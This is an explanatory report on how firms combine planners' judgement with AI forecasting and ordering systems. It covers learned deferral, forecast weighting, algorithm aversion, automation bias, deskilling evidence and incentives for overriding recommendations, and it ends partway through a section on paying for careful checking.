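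Sending the system's least certain decisions to a person works less well when the person is equally uncertain about them. For example, a shop's umbrella sales may vary widely with the weather, while a factory canteen buys another product steadily. The system's umbrella forecasts are less certain, so it sends those orders to the planner, who can't predict next week's rain any better. It orders the canteen's product without asking, although the planner has heard that the factory will close. Because a system's confidence often stays high after a distribution shift, it is most likely to miss the planner's information when that information is most valuable.

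*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) explains that good automation depends on estimating both the algorithm's error and the person's error for each case. A confidence threshold uses only the estimate of the algorithm's error. Imdahl similarly says in the press release that the task is to predict where people can contribute, rather than simply to leave them the difficult decisions.

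### Learned deferral

Learned deferral estimates both errors. The system learns from past cases where the model and the person each tend to go wrong, and then assigns each new case to one of them. If m(x) is the model's expected loss on case x and h(x) is the person's, the system should hand over the case when

m(x) − h(x) > cost of the person's time

Usually the person then decides the case, whereas targeted automation asks whether their review would improve an existing recommendation.

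The method can also choose which person should make a decision. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this on small, degraded photographs, with three groups of people standing in for experts. The researchers made each group reliable on only some kinds of object, and the system learned to send each picture to a suitable group. A firm could similarly learn which planner handles fresh food best and which handles imports best.

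Training such a system requires examples of each person's decisions, though perhaps not many. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), about 50 labelled examples per expert were enough to close most of the gap to a system with full information, provided the labels were good. On one set of photographs, the model alone was right 76.3 per cent of the time, and adding strong simulated experts raised this by almost 13 percentage points.

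Operational decisions are harder to learn from than photographs. A photograph has a correct label, and any number of people can label it. But a shop places only one order each week and may never learn how good the alternatives were. Rare cases also take a long time to accumulate. If one order in 500 involves a supplier in financial trouble, a planner will see 50 such orders only after about 25,000 orders. Meanwhile, new buyers improve, experienced ones leave, and tired ones make more mistakes, so a system that learned from last year's planners may send the wrong cases to the current ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes, and cites research on fatigue and mental underload in partly automated cars.

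### Stakes, reversibility and time

A firm with no useful data yet can start by considering what kind of decision it faces. *Decide where human judgment stays*, guidance from the software company GitLab, recommends that people keep decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, while agents handle limited, checkable tasks in which mistakes are easy to undo. It advises settling this division of work before the agent acts and reconsidering it at fixed intervals, such as every quarter. The advice is sensible, but it is a company's practice, and GitLab presents no test of whether it improves decisions.

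High stakes alone are a poor reason for review, because they raise the cost of planners' mistakes as well as the value of their corrections. Suppose each routine change gained or lost 500 instead of 50, and still helped only 40 per cent of the time. The changes would then lose an average of 3 per order reviewed instead of 0.30, and the total loss with the planner's time included would be 5 instead of 2.30. Reviewing high-stakes orders pays only if planners are right often enough, either already or after the firm finds a way to improve their judgement.

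Reversibility affects when the review should happen. If the firm can cancel an order free of charge until six in the evening, the system can place it at once and a planner can check it in the afternoon. A mistake can then do little harm, provided someone notices it before six. An order for parts made to the firm's own drawings may be impossible to cancel after an hour, so any review has to happen before the order is placed. A rule based on reversibility fails when cancelling is formally possible but has harmful consequences, for instance when the supplier resents it and stops accepting rush orders.

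A review can't improve a decision if it finishes after the decision has to be made. Chen and colleagues point out that a model controlling a physical system has to produce its decisions while the system can still use them. The same is true of a planner. If a van will reach a closed road in 30 seconds and a dispatcher needs three minutes to study the map, the dispatcher can help only by setting rules for closures in advance. When a decision can wait but the delay causes losses, those losses count against reviewing it.

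Time also limits how many orders can go to review. The 200 unusual orders in the example would take ten hours to review, so one planner with two hours before the supplier's deadline can review only 40. The firm should rank them by expected net gain per minute of review and start at the top. If the firm chose orders by stakes alone, the planner might spend those two hours on large, steady orders that they wouldn't change.

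### Rare and costly cases

Among cases with little data, new products are easier to handle. A firm can have planners review all of them at first, then automate them once the log shows that planners' changes no longer help enough to justify the time they take. This agrees with *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, in which merchants' overrides raised profit on products in their growth stage.

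Very rare errors may never provide enough data. Suppose that about once in 50,000 orders the system confuses cases with single units and buys a year's supply of something perishable, at a cost of 500,000. A firm placing 1,000 orders a week would make this error about once a year. If a reviewer would catch it 30 per cent of the time, each review is worth an extra 0.3 × 500,000 / 50,000 = 3, which would turn the loss of 2.30 on each routine review into a gain of 0.70.

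The log is almost no help in finding this out. There is about a 35 per cent chance that a full year of 52,000 orders contains no such error. Even if it contains none, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 52,000, by a common statistical rule for events that haven't yet happened. At that rate, catching the error would be worth almost 9 per review. To show that the error is too rare to justify a cost of 2 per review, the firm would need about 225,000 orders without one. That is more than four years of data, and the firm will probably have changed the system by then.

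Targeted automation and learned deferral depend on past examples, so they tend to treat such an order as routine. A confidence threshold fails if the system assigns high confidence to an order in the wrong units. A rule based on stakes does better because the size of the order is visible before it goes out, but the reviewer still has to notice the problem. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and made smaller corrections when they did. If the reviewer's chance of catching the unit error is 10 per cent instead of 30, the extra value of each review falls to 1 and no longer covers the cost of the review.

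Blocking the error directly is usually cheaper than reviewing every order. A limit that stops orders above, for example, five times the product's largest past order can be set without estimating how often the mistake occurs, and it interrupts the planner only when an order exceeds it. If the limit catches 80 per cent of these errors, the value of reviewing every order to find the rest falls from 3 to 0.60.

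A manager can work out how common an expensive error must be to justify review, even if no limit can describe the error in advance. If a review costs 2 and has a 30 per cent chance of catching an error that would lose 500,000, it breaks even when the error occurs once in 75,000 orders, or about once every year and a half at this firm. People who have worked there for ten years may know whether they have seen more than six or seven such errors in that time, even if the current system has never made one.

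## Bringing human judgement into the decision

When an order goes to a planner, the firm must also decide what the planner may do with it. The planner could replace the system's number, change it within limits, provide a second estimate for a program to average with the system's, or only report information the system lacks. In experiments, a person usually sees a recommendation and then makes the final decision, an arrangement that has performed poorly.

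### How combinations perform on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The review reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Compared with the better of the two working alone, combinations scored −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of about 2 points. Compared with people alone, combinations scored +0.64. So a firm that only checks whether planners do better with the system than without it will usually see a gain, even if the system alone would have done better still.

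Combining people and AI had an effect of −0.27 on tasks where people chose among a fixed set of options and +0.19 on tasks where they created something open-ended. The positive figure comes from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Decisions about orders, shift plans and routes mostly resemble choosing among fixed options.

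The benefit of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

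In those tasks, the person and the system assessed the same review or bird, and the person had no one like the canteen manager to ask. The averages therefore apply better to orders where the planner has no private information than to cases like the factory tip. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one arrangement.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat their earlier review for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers and 1,955 results, almost none of them in the first review. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when unusual experiments are left out. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether keeping the person was worthwhile. AI agents did the searching, screening and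 data extraction for this preprint, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. One exploratory result favours splitting a task into parts over having the person and the AI both do all of it. The classroom ordering experiment, in which people with an agent's advice beat both the agent and people working without it, is an exception to the general pattern.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) challenge the pessimistic reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 papers included such feedback. Human–AI combinations in those studies scored +0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, compared with −0.17 in the rest. Neither figure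 is clearly different from zero, and no study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Planners get feedback every week, but it is noisy. Suppose weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the model forecasts 100 and the planner forecasts 80. The planner's forecast will be closer whenever demand falls below 90, which happens in about 31 per cent of weeks. A planner who remembers some of those weeks can easily conclude that their forecasts are better than the model's. Over 20 independent weeks, the chance that the planner's forecast is closer more than half the time is only about 2 per cent. It would therefore make sense to show planners a running comparison of their forecasts with the model's.

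### One weight for every week

Write m for the model's forecast and p for the planner's. Many ways of combining them fit one formula:

final forecast = m + w × (p − m)

With w = 0 the firm ignores the planner, with w = 1 it ignores the model, and with w = 0.5 it averages the two.

The best weight w on the planner's forecast can change completely from one week to the next. In an ordinary week, for example, mean demand is 100 and the model forecasts 100, but the planner forecasts 80 after a slow Monday. Equal weights give 90, which is 10 too low, and the best w is 0. The next week, the planner knows that the factory has closed and correctly forecasts mean demand of 60, while the model still forecasts 100. Equal weights now give 80, which is 20 too high, and the best w is 1.

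*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes a mistake called naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. As a result, they adjust the algorithm's prediction too little when they know something important and too much when they don't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's predictions. Naive weighting raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

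The table applies several arrangements to the two weeks, using the shop's usual costs and its usual margin of 17 units above the forecast. The last column assumes that a decisive tip arrives in one week out of ten.

| Arrangement | Forecast, ordinary week | Expected cost | Forecast, week with a tip | Expected cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's forecast stands | 100 | 28 | 100 | 57 | 31 |
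| The planner's forecast replaces it | 80 | 45 | 60 | 28 | 43 |
| The planner can move it by at most 10 | 90 | 32 | 90 | 47 | 33 |
| A program averages the two | 90 | 32 | 80 | 38 | 33 |
| The planner reports only what the model lacks | 100 | 28 | 60 | 28 | 28 |

With these numbers, averaging is cheaper than ignoring the planner only if tips arrive in more than about one week in six. The last row is an ideal case because it assumes the planner judges the effect of the closure exactly.

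People make other mistakes when they combine forecasts. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). A planner also ignores overlap when last week's high sales lead both the planner and the model to forecast 130, and the planner treats the two forecasts as independent signs of a lasting rise. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this neglect of correlation. In the model, the value of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to the person's knowledge, so a very accurate system may add little if it repeats the person's own evidence.

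The radiology study concluded that, unless somebody can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result from its fact-checking experiment. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing its predictions to the people who handled the rest added negligible benefit.

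For the shop, dividing the orders this strictly would lose the factory tip, since the canteen's steady orders would go to the system.

### Free overrides, caps and algorithm aversion

A free override lets the planner change the number for any reason, including to correct an error that nobody foresaw, such as an order entered in cases instead of single units. It needs no new software and makes clear who chose the number. But the system cannot treat an override based on a tip about the factory differently from one based on a hunch after a slow day.

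A cap limits how far the planner can move the number. In the table, a cap of 10 units saves 13 in the ordinary week compared with replacing the forecast, and costs 19 more in the week with the tip. Caps also stop some typing errors. However, in the forecasting records of the four companies, large changes were in the right direction more often than small ones, so a simple cap would have trimmed the changes most likely to rest on real information and left the others alone. Very large increases did much of the harm. A firm could therefore cap only increases, and reject changes too small to be worth making. Letting planners exceed the cap if they give a reason that a colleague can check would also help.

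A stronger argument for caps is that they can make people willing to use the system at all. Algorithm aversion is when people reject an algorithm that outperforms them, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in a 2015 paper, *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

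The shop's planner would soon have reason to feel this way. A correct order of 117 falls short one week in five, so the chance of at least one shortage is about 59 per cent in the first four weeks and 89 per cent in the first ten. Telling the planner beforehand to expect about ten shortages a year might help, though that is an untested guess.

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the changes allowed made little difference to this choice, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot. Letting planners adjust forecasts by only a few units may therefore be enough to win their acceptance while limiting the damage from hunches. Firms would still have to find out whether that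 acceptance lasts outside an experiment, once the limit has stopped a planner from making a larger change for a good reason.

People don't always distrust algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a 2018 study of transparent models, notes that Logg's participants had no information about the quality of the predictions. People may therefore start out trusting algorithms and stop when they see errors, though errors don't always have this effect. In experiments by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues cite, people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a person, and continued to do so after seeing the system err. Planners may trust or distrust a new system, so a firm should measure how its own planners respond.

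A high rate of overrides is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because the term applies only when the algorithm performs better than the person. Merchants who changed forecasts for new products, for example, were right to do so. A low rate can also come from automation bias, in which planners accept the output without checking it enough.

### Averaging

In averaging, the planner writes down an estimate, preferably before seeing the model's, and a program combines the two, so the planner does not decide how much weight each gets. This arrangement has the best general record. Berger and colleagues, who argue that interactive experiments underrate people, note that the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements are "well documented". These gains shrink when the human and the AI make similar errors.

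A firm with a log of past changes can estimate the best constant weight to give a planner's changes by regressing the model's past errors on them and using the slope. For the merchants whose forecast changes raised profit, the slope was about 0.87, so using 87 per cent of each change would have been barely better than using all of it. The weight matters more for planners whose changes are less accurate. If a planner's changes have a variance of 1,000 and only 0.4 of each unit corrects a real error, using the changes in full raises the variance of the forecast error by 200, while using 40 per cent of each change lowers it by 160.

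A constant weight set by a program still has the same problem in the week of the tip. One solution is to estimate a separate weight for each type of reason planners give for their changes. Changes labelled "customer told us" might get a weight of 0.9, and those labelled "feels low" a weight of 0.1. Planners would soon learn which label gets their changes through, so someone would have to check the labels now and then.

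Another way is to weight each estimate by the confidence attached to it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) tested this on image classification and on forecasting neuroscience results, and combining people with one or more machines consistently improved performance. Suppose the planner's and the model's errors are unrelated and, in an ordinary week, have standard deviations of 20 and 5 respectively. The planner's estimate then gets 25/(400 + 25), or about 6 per cent, of the weight, and the combined forecast is about 99.

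In the week with the tip, the planner is much more confident and reports an error of 5. The model has no data on the closure, so its error estimate also stays at 5. The two therefore get equal weight, and the combined forecast is 80, as far off as before. To get a forecast near 60, the program would need to use an error of about 40 for the model that week, which only the planner can supply.

### Asking for the missing fact

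A firm can avoid the problem by asking the planner for an adjustment to the algorithm's forecast instead of a forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking for a "private information adjustment", which is how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use. The planner answers 0 in the ordinary week, whatever happened on Monday, and −40 in the week of the closure.

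It might seem that the firm could get the same number by subtracting the model's forecast from the planner's. That works only if the planner handles the public data (the sales history, prices and calendar) without error. Let Z be the true effect of the private information, u the planner's random error in using the public data, and v the random error in judging the private information. After the program subtracts what the public data imply, the two questions leave it with

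from a direct forecast: Z + u + v

from an adjustment: Z + v

Suppose Z has a standard deviation of 15 units, u of 10 and v of 5. Without the planner, the typical error in mean demand is 15. Used as well as possible, the planner's direct forecast reduces this error to about 9, and the planner's adjustment reduces it to about 4.7. If u were zero, asking for a forecast and asking for an adjustment would work equally well. If the planner were poor at judging private information, with v at 15, the errors would again be close, at 11.5 with the forecast and 10.6 with the adjustment.

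This is a simplified version of the argument in Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, who proved the general result and found support for it in experiments with students and online workers. People in such experiments have no stock target to meet, but a buyer who wants to hold less stock can bias an adjustment downward as easily as a forecast.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies of the same kind. In one experiment, they told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and prediction error fell by 25 per cent. In another, they steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent. The first remedy takes little effort. The shop's screen could list past sales, price, calendar and weather as already included, which would also stop a planner from adding 30 units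 for a heatwave that is already in the forecast.

The screen could then have fields for the planner to enter what they know that is not on the list, how many units it is worth, and how likely it is to be true. The likelihood matters because a tip with a 70 per cent chance of being right calls for an order of 96, not 77. If marketing displays recur, the planner can just record that there is one, and the model can estimate the effect after enough of them. The canteen's closure happens once, so someone has to estimate its effect.

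Sometimes the planner cannot give one number but can list plausible answers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person proposes a set of answers, then the AI removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones that the person missed. For example, if a dispatcher thinks a lorry is late because of customs or a breakdown, the AI might drop "breakdown" and add "wrong depot". The AI includes any answer whose estimated probability meets a threshold, using one threshold for answers the person proposed and another for the rest.

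The firm sets limits on how often the AI may remove a correct answer that the person included and how often it may fail to add one that the person left out. The program sets the thresholds from past cases. In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, the joint sets contained the right answer more often than the person's or the AI's own sets, or were smaller, or both. The method needs records of the person's mistakes, which may be scarce. To guarantee recovering 90 per cent of missed answers, the program needs at least nine past cases in which the person missed the right answer. With fewer, it has to include every possible outcome. The method produces a list of possible outcomes, so somebody must still decide what to do about the lorry.

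### Recommendations that allow for people's responses

Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem tested warehouse software that built packers' likely changes into its recommendations. This worked because the changes could be predicted from recorded data and because packers saved time when the software had already made them.

It is riskier to do the same with a habit the firm thinks is wrong. Suppose a nervous planner adds 20 units to every recommendation. The system could recommend 97 so that the final order is 117. Once the planner notices, they are likely to add 40, and after that nobody can tell what a recommendation means. In the week of the tip, a planner who takes the lowered figure as the true recommendation would also cut it too far. Showing the planner what the extra 20 units have cost is slower but does not distort the recommendations.

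Advice that assumes full compliance can go wrong in other ways. A system might recommend a small order this week and a large one next week, when delivery is cheaper. If the planner accepts the small order but trims the large one, the shop can run shorter of stock than if the planner had ignored both recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) show that ignoring such partial adherence can leave results worse than before the firm had a system.

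McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) take into account what the person would do without a recommendation. Their framework, which they illustrate with an online experiment on a simulated hiring task, treats a recommendation as something that may or may not change the decision. The gain can be large. Suppose a planner working alone handles 80 of 100 orders correctly, and the system is right on 70 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20. A planner who always follows the system gets 85 right. If the system made recommendations only on the 20 orders the planner gets wrong, the same planner would get 95 right. No firm can identify those 20 exactly, but the log of past overrides gives some idea of which they are.

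### Explanations and stated confidence

Many systems explain each recommendation, but the evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 review found that they had no significant effect on how well people and systems performed together. *AutoAnalysis* associates them with larger gains over people working alone, which is an easier standard to meet than outperforming whichever of the person or the system does better alone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) compared a clear model that used few facts with an opaque one that used many. Its first measure did not show a difference between the two models, so it then measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the model's.

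Explanations may help only when people also get feedback on outcomes. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, studies that provided both showed a gain of 0.30 over the better of the person or the AI alone, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its range includes zero. Studies that provided explanations without feedback showed a clear loss of 0.31. This may be because a fluent explanation makes any recommendation more convincing, and people need to see outcomes to tell good reasons from bad ones.

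The content of the explanation probably matters too. Telling planners that the model has no information about customers' plans helps them recognize when they know something it doesn't. An explanation such as "recent sales contributed +12 units" describes the model but doesn't help them decide whether to change the order. This may be why a bare list of the facts used did well in the demand experiment, while explanations in general have not.

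Showing a forecast's uncertainty does not reliably help people judge it either. The 2024 review found no significant effect from displaying the AI's confidence. In experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's, for example of COVID-19 deaths by a future date. They were somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's when it came with a confidence interval. It made no difference whether the interval was 75 or 95 per cent, or whether the advice was good.

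An interval can therefore make a forecast more persuasive without making it more accurate. This could do harm after a distribution shift, because the system keeps reporting its old range of 67 to 133 even though demand has changed. The planner can still use the range to judge whether a tip is big enough to matter. A rumoured event that might reduce demand by 5 units would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but one that would bring an average week down to 60, below the bottom of the range, is worth a phone call to check.

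## Keeping human oversight effective

A planner who has 18 seconds for each order will not spend a few minutes calling the factory, but the planner's name still goes on all 400 approvals. Oversight of this kind is nominal, because almost every decision would be the same without the person. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare advertising such roles to greenwashing. They suggest that anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" should ask what effect the human has.

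### More alerts than minutes

Suppose a dispatcher watches deliveries of chilled food. The software raises an alert when a lorry may arrive late or too warm, and the dispatcher needs three minutes on average to read the map, ring the driver and decide. With n dispatchers and λ alerts per hour, each taking m minutes, the share of their time that reviews take up is

λ × m / (60 × n)

One dispatcher with 18 alerts an hour is busy 90 per cent of the time. Alerts come in bunches, so they queue, even though this workload may look like efficient staffing. The table shows the waits if alerts arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. We assume that after 15 minutes the lorry has passed the last depot where it could unload.

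| Alerts per hour | Time busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes | 8% |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 55% |

At 24 alerts an hour, the backlog grows by about 4 every hour, and by the end of an eight-hour shift a new alert waits more than an hour and a half. At 18 alerts an hour, adding a second dispatcher cuts the average wait from 27 minutes to less than one minute, though each dispatcher is then idle more than half the time. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* cites research on congested services that found the extra capacity needed to benefit from AI can make adopting it unprofitable.

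Most dispatchers who fall behind will work faster instead of letting the queue grow. At 60 alerts an hour, a dispatcher has one minute for each, which is enough time to read the alert but not to contact the driver. That leaves little basis for disagreeing with the software. Hotel managers seem to face a similar problem. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* summarises a study by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner in which managers found it difficult to adjust room prices because the system recommended so many. Managers who leave a recommended price unchanged may not have had time to review it.

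More time would not help a planner who has no independent information. Suppose the approval screen shows the recommended order of 117, the forecast of 100 and the last eight weeks of sales. These figures agree because the system calculated the first two from the third. A planner who hasn't heard about the competitor's closure can only check the arithmetic.

The planner must also be able to refuse. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a form and a manager's signature, most doubtful orders will go through. If the order goes out at six o'clock whether or not anyone has answered, the planner is only being informed. Wilson and colleagues think the word "loop" hides this difference. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending them news, usually without expecting them to act, whereas a person in a control loop changes what the machine does.

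### Rare errors and automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output without enough checking, can lead a planner to approve a wrong order or to overlook an empty shelf because no alert appeared. Whether skipping a check is a mistake depends on how often errors occur and how much harm they cause.

If one order in 1,000 is wrong, a planner who handles 50 a day sees a wrong one about once a month, whether the error costs 500 or 50,000. After weeks of correct orders, the planner can reasonably expect the next one to be correct too, and will find it hard to read it as if it might be wrong.

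A better AI system can make human oversight less effective. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's popular account of the experiment, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse choices than those with a low-quality AI or none. Collins questions that reading, so the experiment is a weak argument for buying a worse system, but it is still a reason to measure the person and the system together after an upgrade.

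The name a firm gives its AI software may affect how carefully people check its work. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on a randomised experiment with human-resources and finance managers by Emma Wiles and researchers from Boston Consulting Group, published in July 2026. Managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker. The effect appeared in organisations that already treated AI agents as staff, with little sign of it elsewhere.

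### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases, often after something has already gone wrong. But because the automation does the routine work, operators lose the practice that would have taught them how the process responds, and their existing skills fade. Later operators also lack the experience that the first ones gained before the plant was automated.

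Bainbridge also doubted that people could do the monitoring. Vigilance research had shown that even a well-motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right.

A planner who reviews by exception is in much the same position. A buyer who orders pasta by hand every week learns that sales of 130 are ordinary and sales of 180 are unusual. Once the system orders the pasta, the buyer sees pasta sales only when something triggers an alert, and gradually loses the sense of what is normal. Reviewing a random sample of routine orders, which a firm may already do to keep its classifier accurate, also gives planners some of the practice they would get from ordering by hand.

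Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Both cost money every week for a benefit that might come once in several years, which may be why firms are tempted to drop them.

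### Measured loss of skill

The most direct measurement comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happens when doctors who regularly use such software work without it.

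*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports the results of a study at four centres in Poland that compared the three months before AI software arrived with the three months after. The study included only procedures done without AI, a total of 1,443 by 19 experienced endoscopists. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found an adenoma in about 184 of the 648 later procedures, 39 more than they did.

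The main criticism is that nobody randomised doctors to a period with or without AI. According to the review, the season, the patients or some other factor could have changed in the same months. Scimex reports that Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledged the limits of an observational study.

Patients' ages would have to change greatly to explain the fall in adenoma detection. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that, in the study's analysis, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma. If doctors found adenomas in 15 per cent of younger patients, they would find them in about 39 per cent of older patients. The share of older patients would then have had to drop from 56 to 31 per cent to explain the whole fall. The analysis also adjusted for age and sex, and the association with AI remained (an odds ratio of 0.69). Unrecorded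 differences are harder to rule out.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. That would be just as bad for the patient, but a firm facing the same problem would want to know the cause, because practice restores a lost skill, while lost attention may need a change in the task.

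Other studies suggest the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings "a reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with the software did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six endoscopists. The two sets of results may be compatible, because beginners can learn from software that points out what they missed, whereas experts have less to learn and may lose their habit of searching carefully.

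The review found direct evidence on deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish colonoscopy study, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for planners. The result may not apply to buyers and dispatchers. Part of their skill is knowing customers and suppliers, and that knowledge fades if they stop talking to them. They also usually learn what demand was, whereas a doctor may never hear about a missed adenoma. The study therefore gives a firm reason to measure its own planners' skills, but the firm may not find the same effect.

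### Blame for saying no

Planners with time, information and skill may still accept a recommendation they doubt because of the consequences they would personally face for accepting or rejecting it. Most proposed remedies for over-reliance, such as explanations and confidence displays, focus on how the individual thinks. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that these remedies do not address the rewards and other external conditions that shape people's behaviour.

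Nikpayam, Kremer and de Véricourt studied such rewards in a laboratory experiment, first circulated in 2024. According to ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, a decision-maker received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it, and a manager then decided the decision-maker's bonus. Depending on the condition, managers saw all, one or none of the recommendations. They paid lower bonuses to people who had not followed the AI, even when that choice was justified and led to a better outcome. Decision-makers then relied on the AI more than they should have.

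The factory tip illustrates the effect. If the planner is 80 per cent sure of it, cutting the order from 117 to 77 gains the shop 0.8 × 29 − 0.2 × 71, or about 9 on average. Suppose the manager takes 20 off the planner's bonus whenever an override goes wrong and adds nothing when one goes right. The planner then loses 4 on average by doing what is best for the shop. If the planner leaves the order at 117 and the factory closes, the manager blames the software for the loss. The managers in the experiment also penalised overrides that worked.

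Evidence from courts suggests that a recommendation can change real decisions by protecting the decision-maker from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent. The results are consistent with judges worrying less about a visible mistake, such as releasing someone who is then arrested for violence, when they can point to the algorithm.

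Reputation can also push people towards overriding the algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which following the algorithm reveals something about a worker's ability, so less skilled workers may reject good advice to avoid looking unskilled. A firm could have both nervous planners who approve everything and ambitious ones who change too much.

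Managers can reduce the pressure on planners to follow the system by judging overrides over many decisions and on what the planner knew at the time. This is much easier if the planner writes a short note before the outcome is known, such as "canteen manager says factory closes Friday". A firm could also have the manager assess the planner's order without seeing the system's recommendation. The manager then couldn't punish the planner for departing from it, although this approach would need a trial first.

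### The price of careful checking

As an AI system improves, it becomes more expensive to keep people checking its output by paying them for good results. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the firm can't see whether a planner has checked an order, only whether the order turned out right, and pays a bonus R for each right one. Checking costs the planner effort worth 2 and always finds an error if there is one. If the system is wrong with probability p, checking raises the planner's expected bonus by p × R, so the planner will check only if

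p × R ≥ 2

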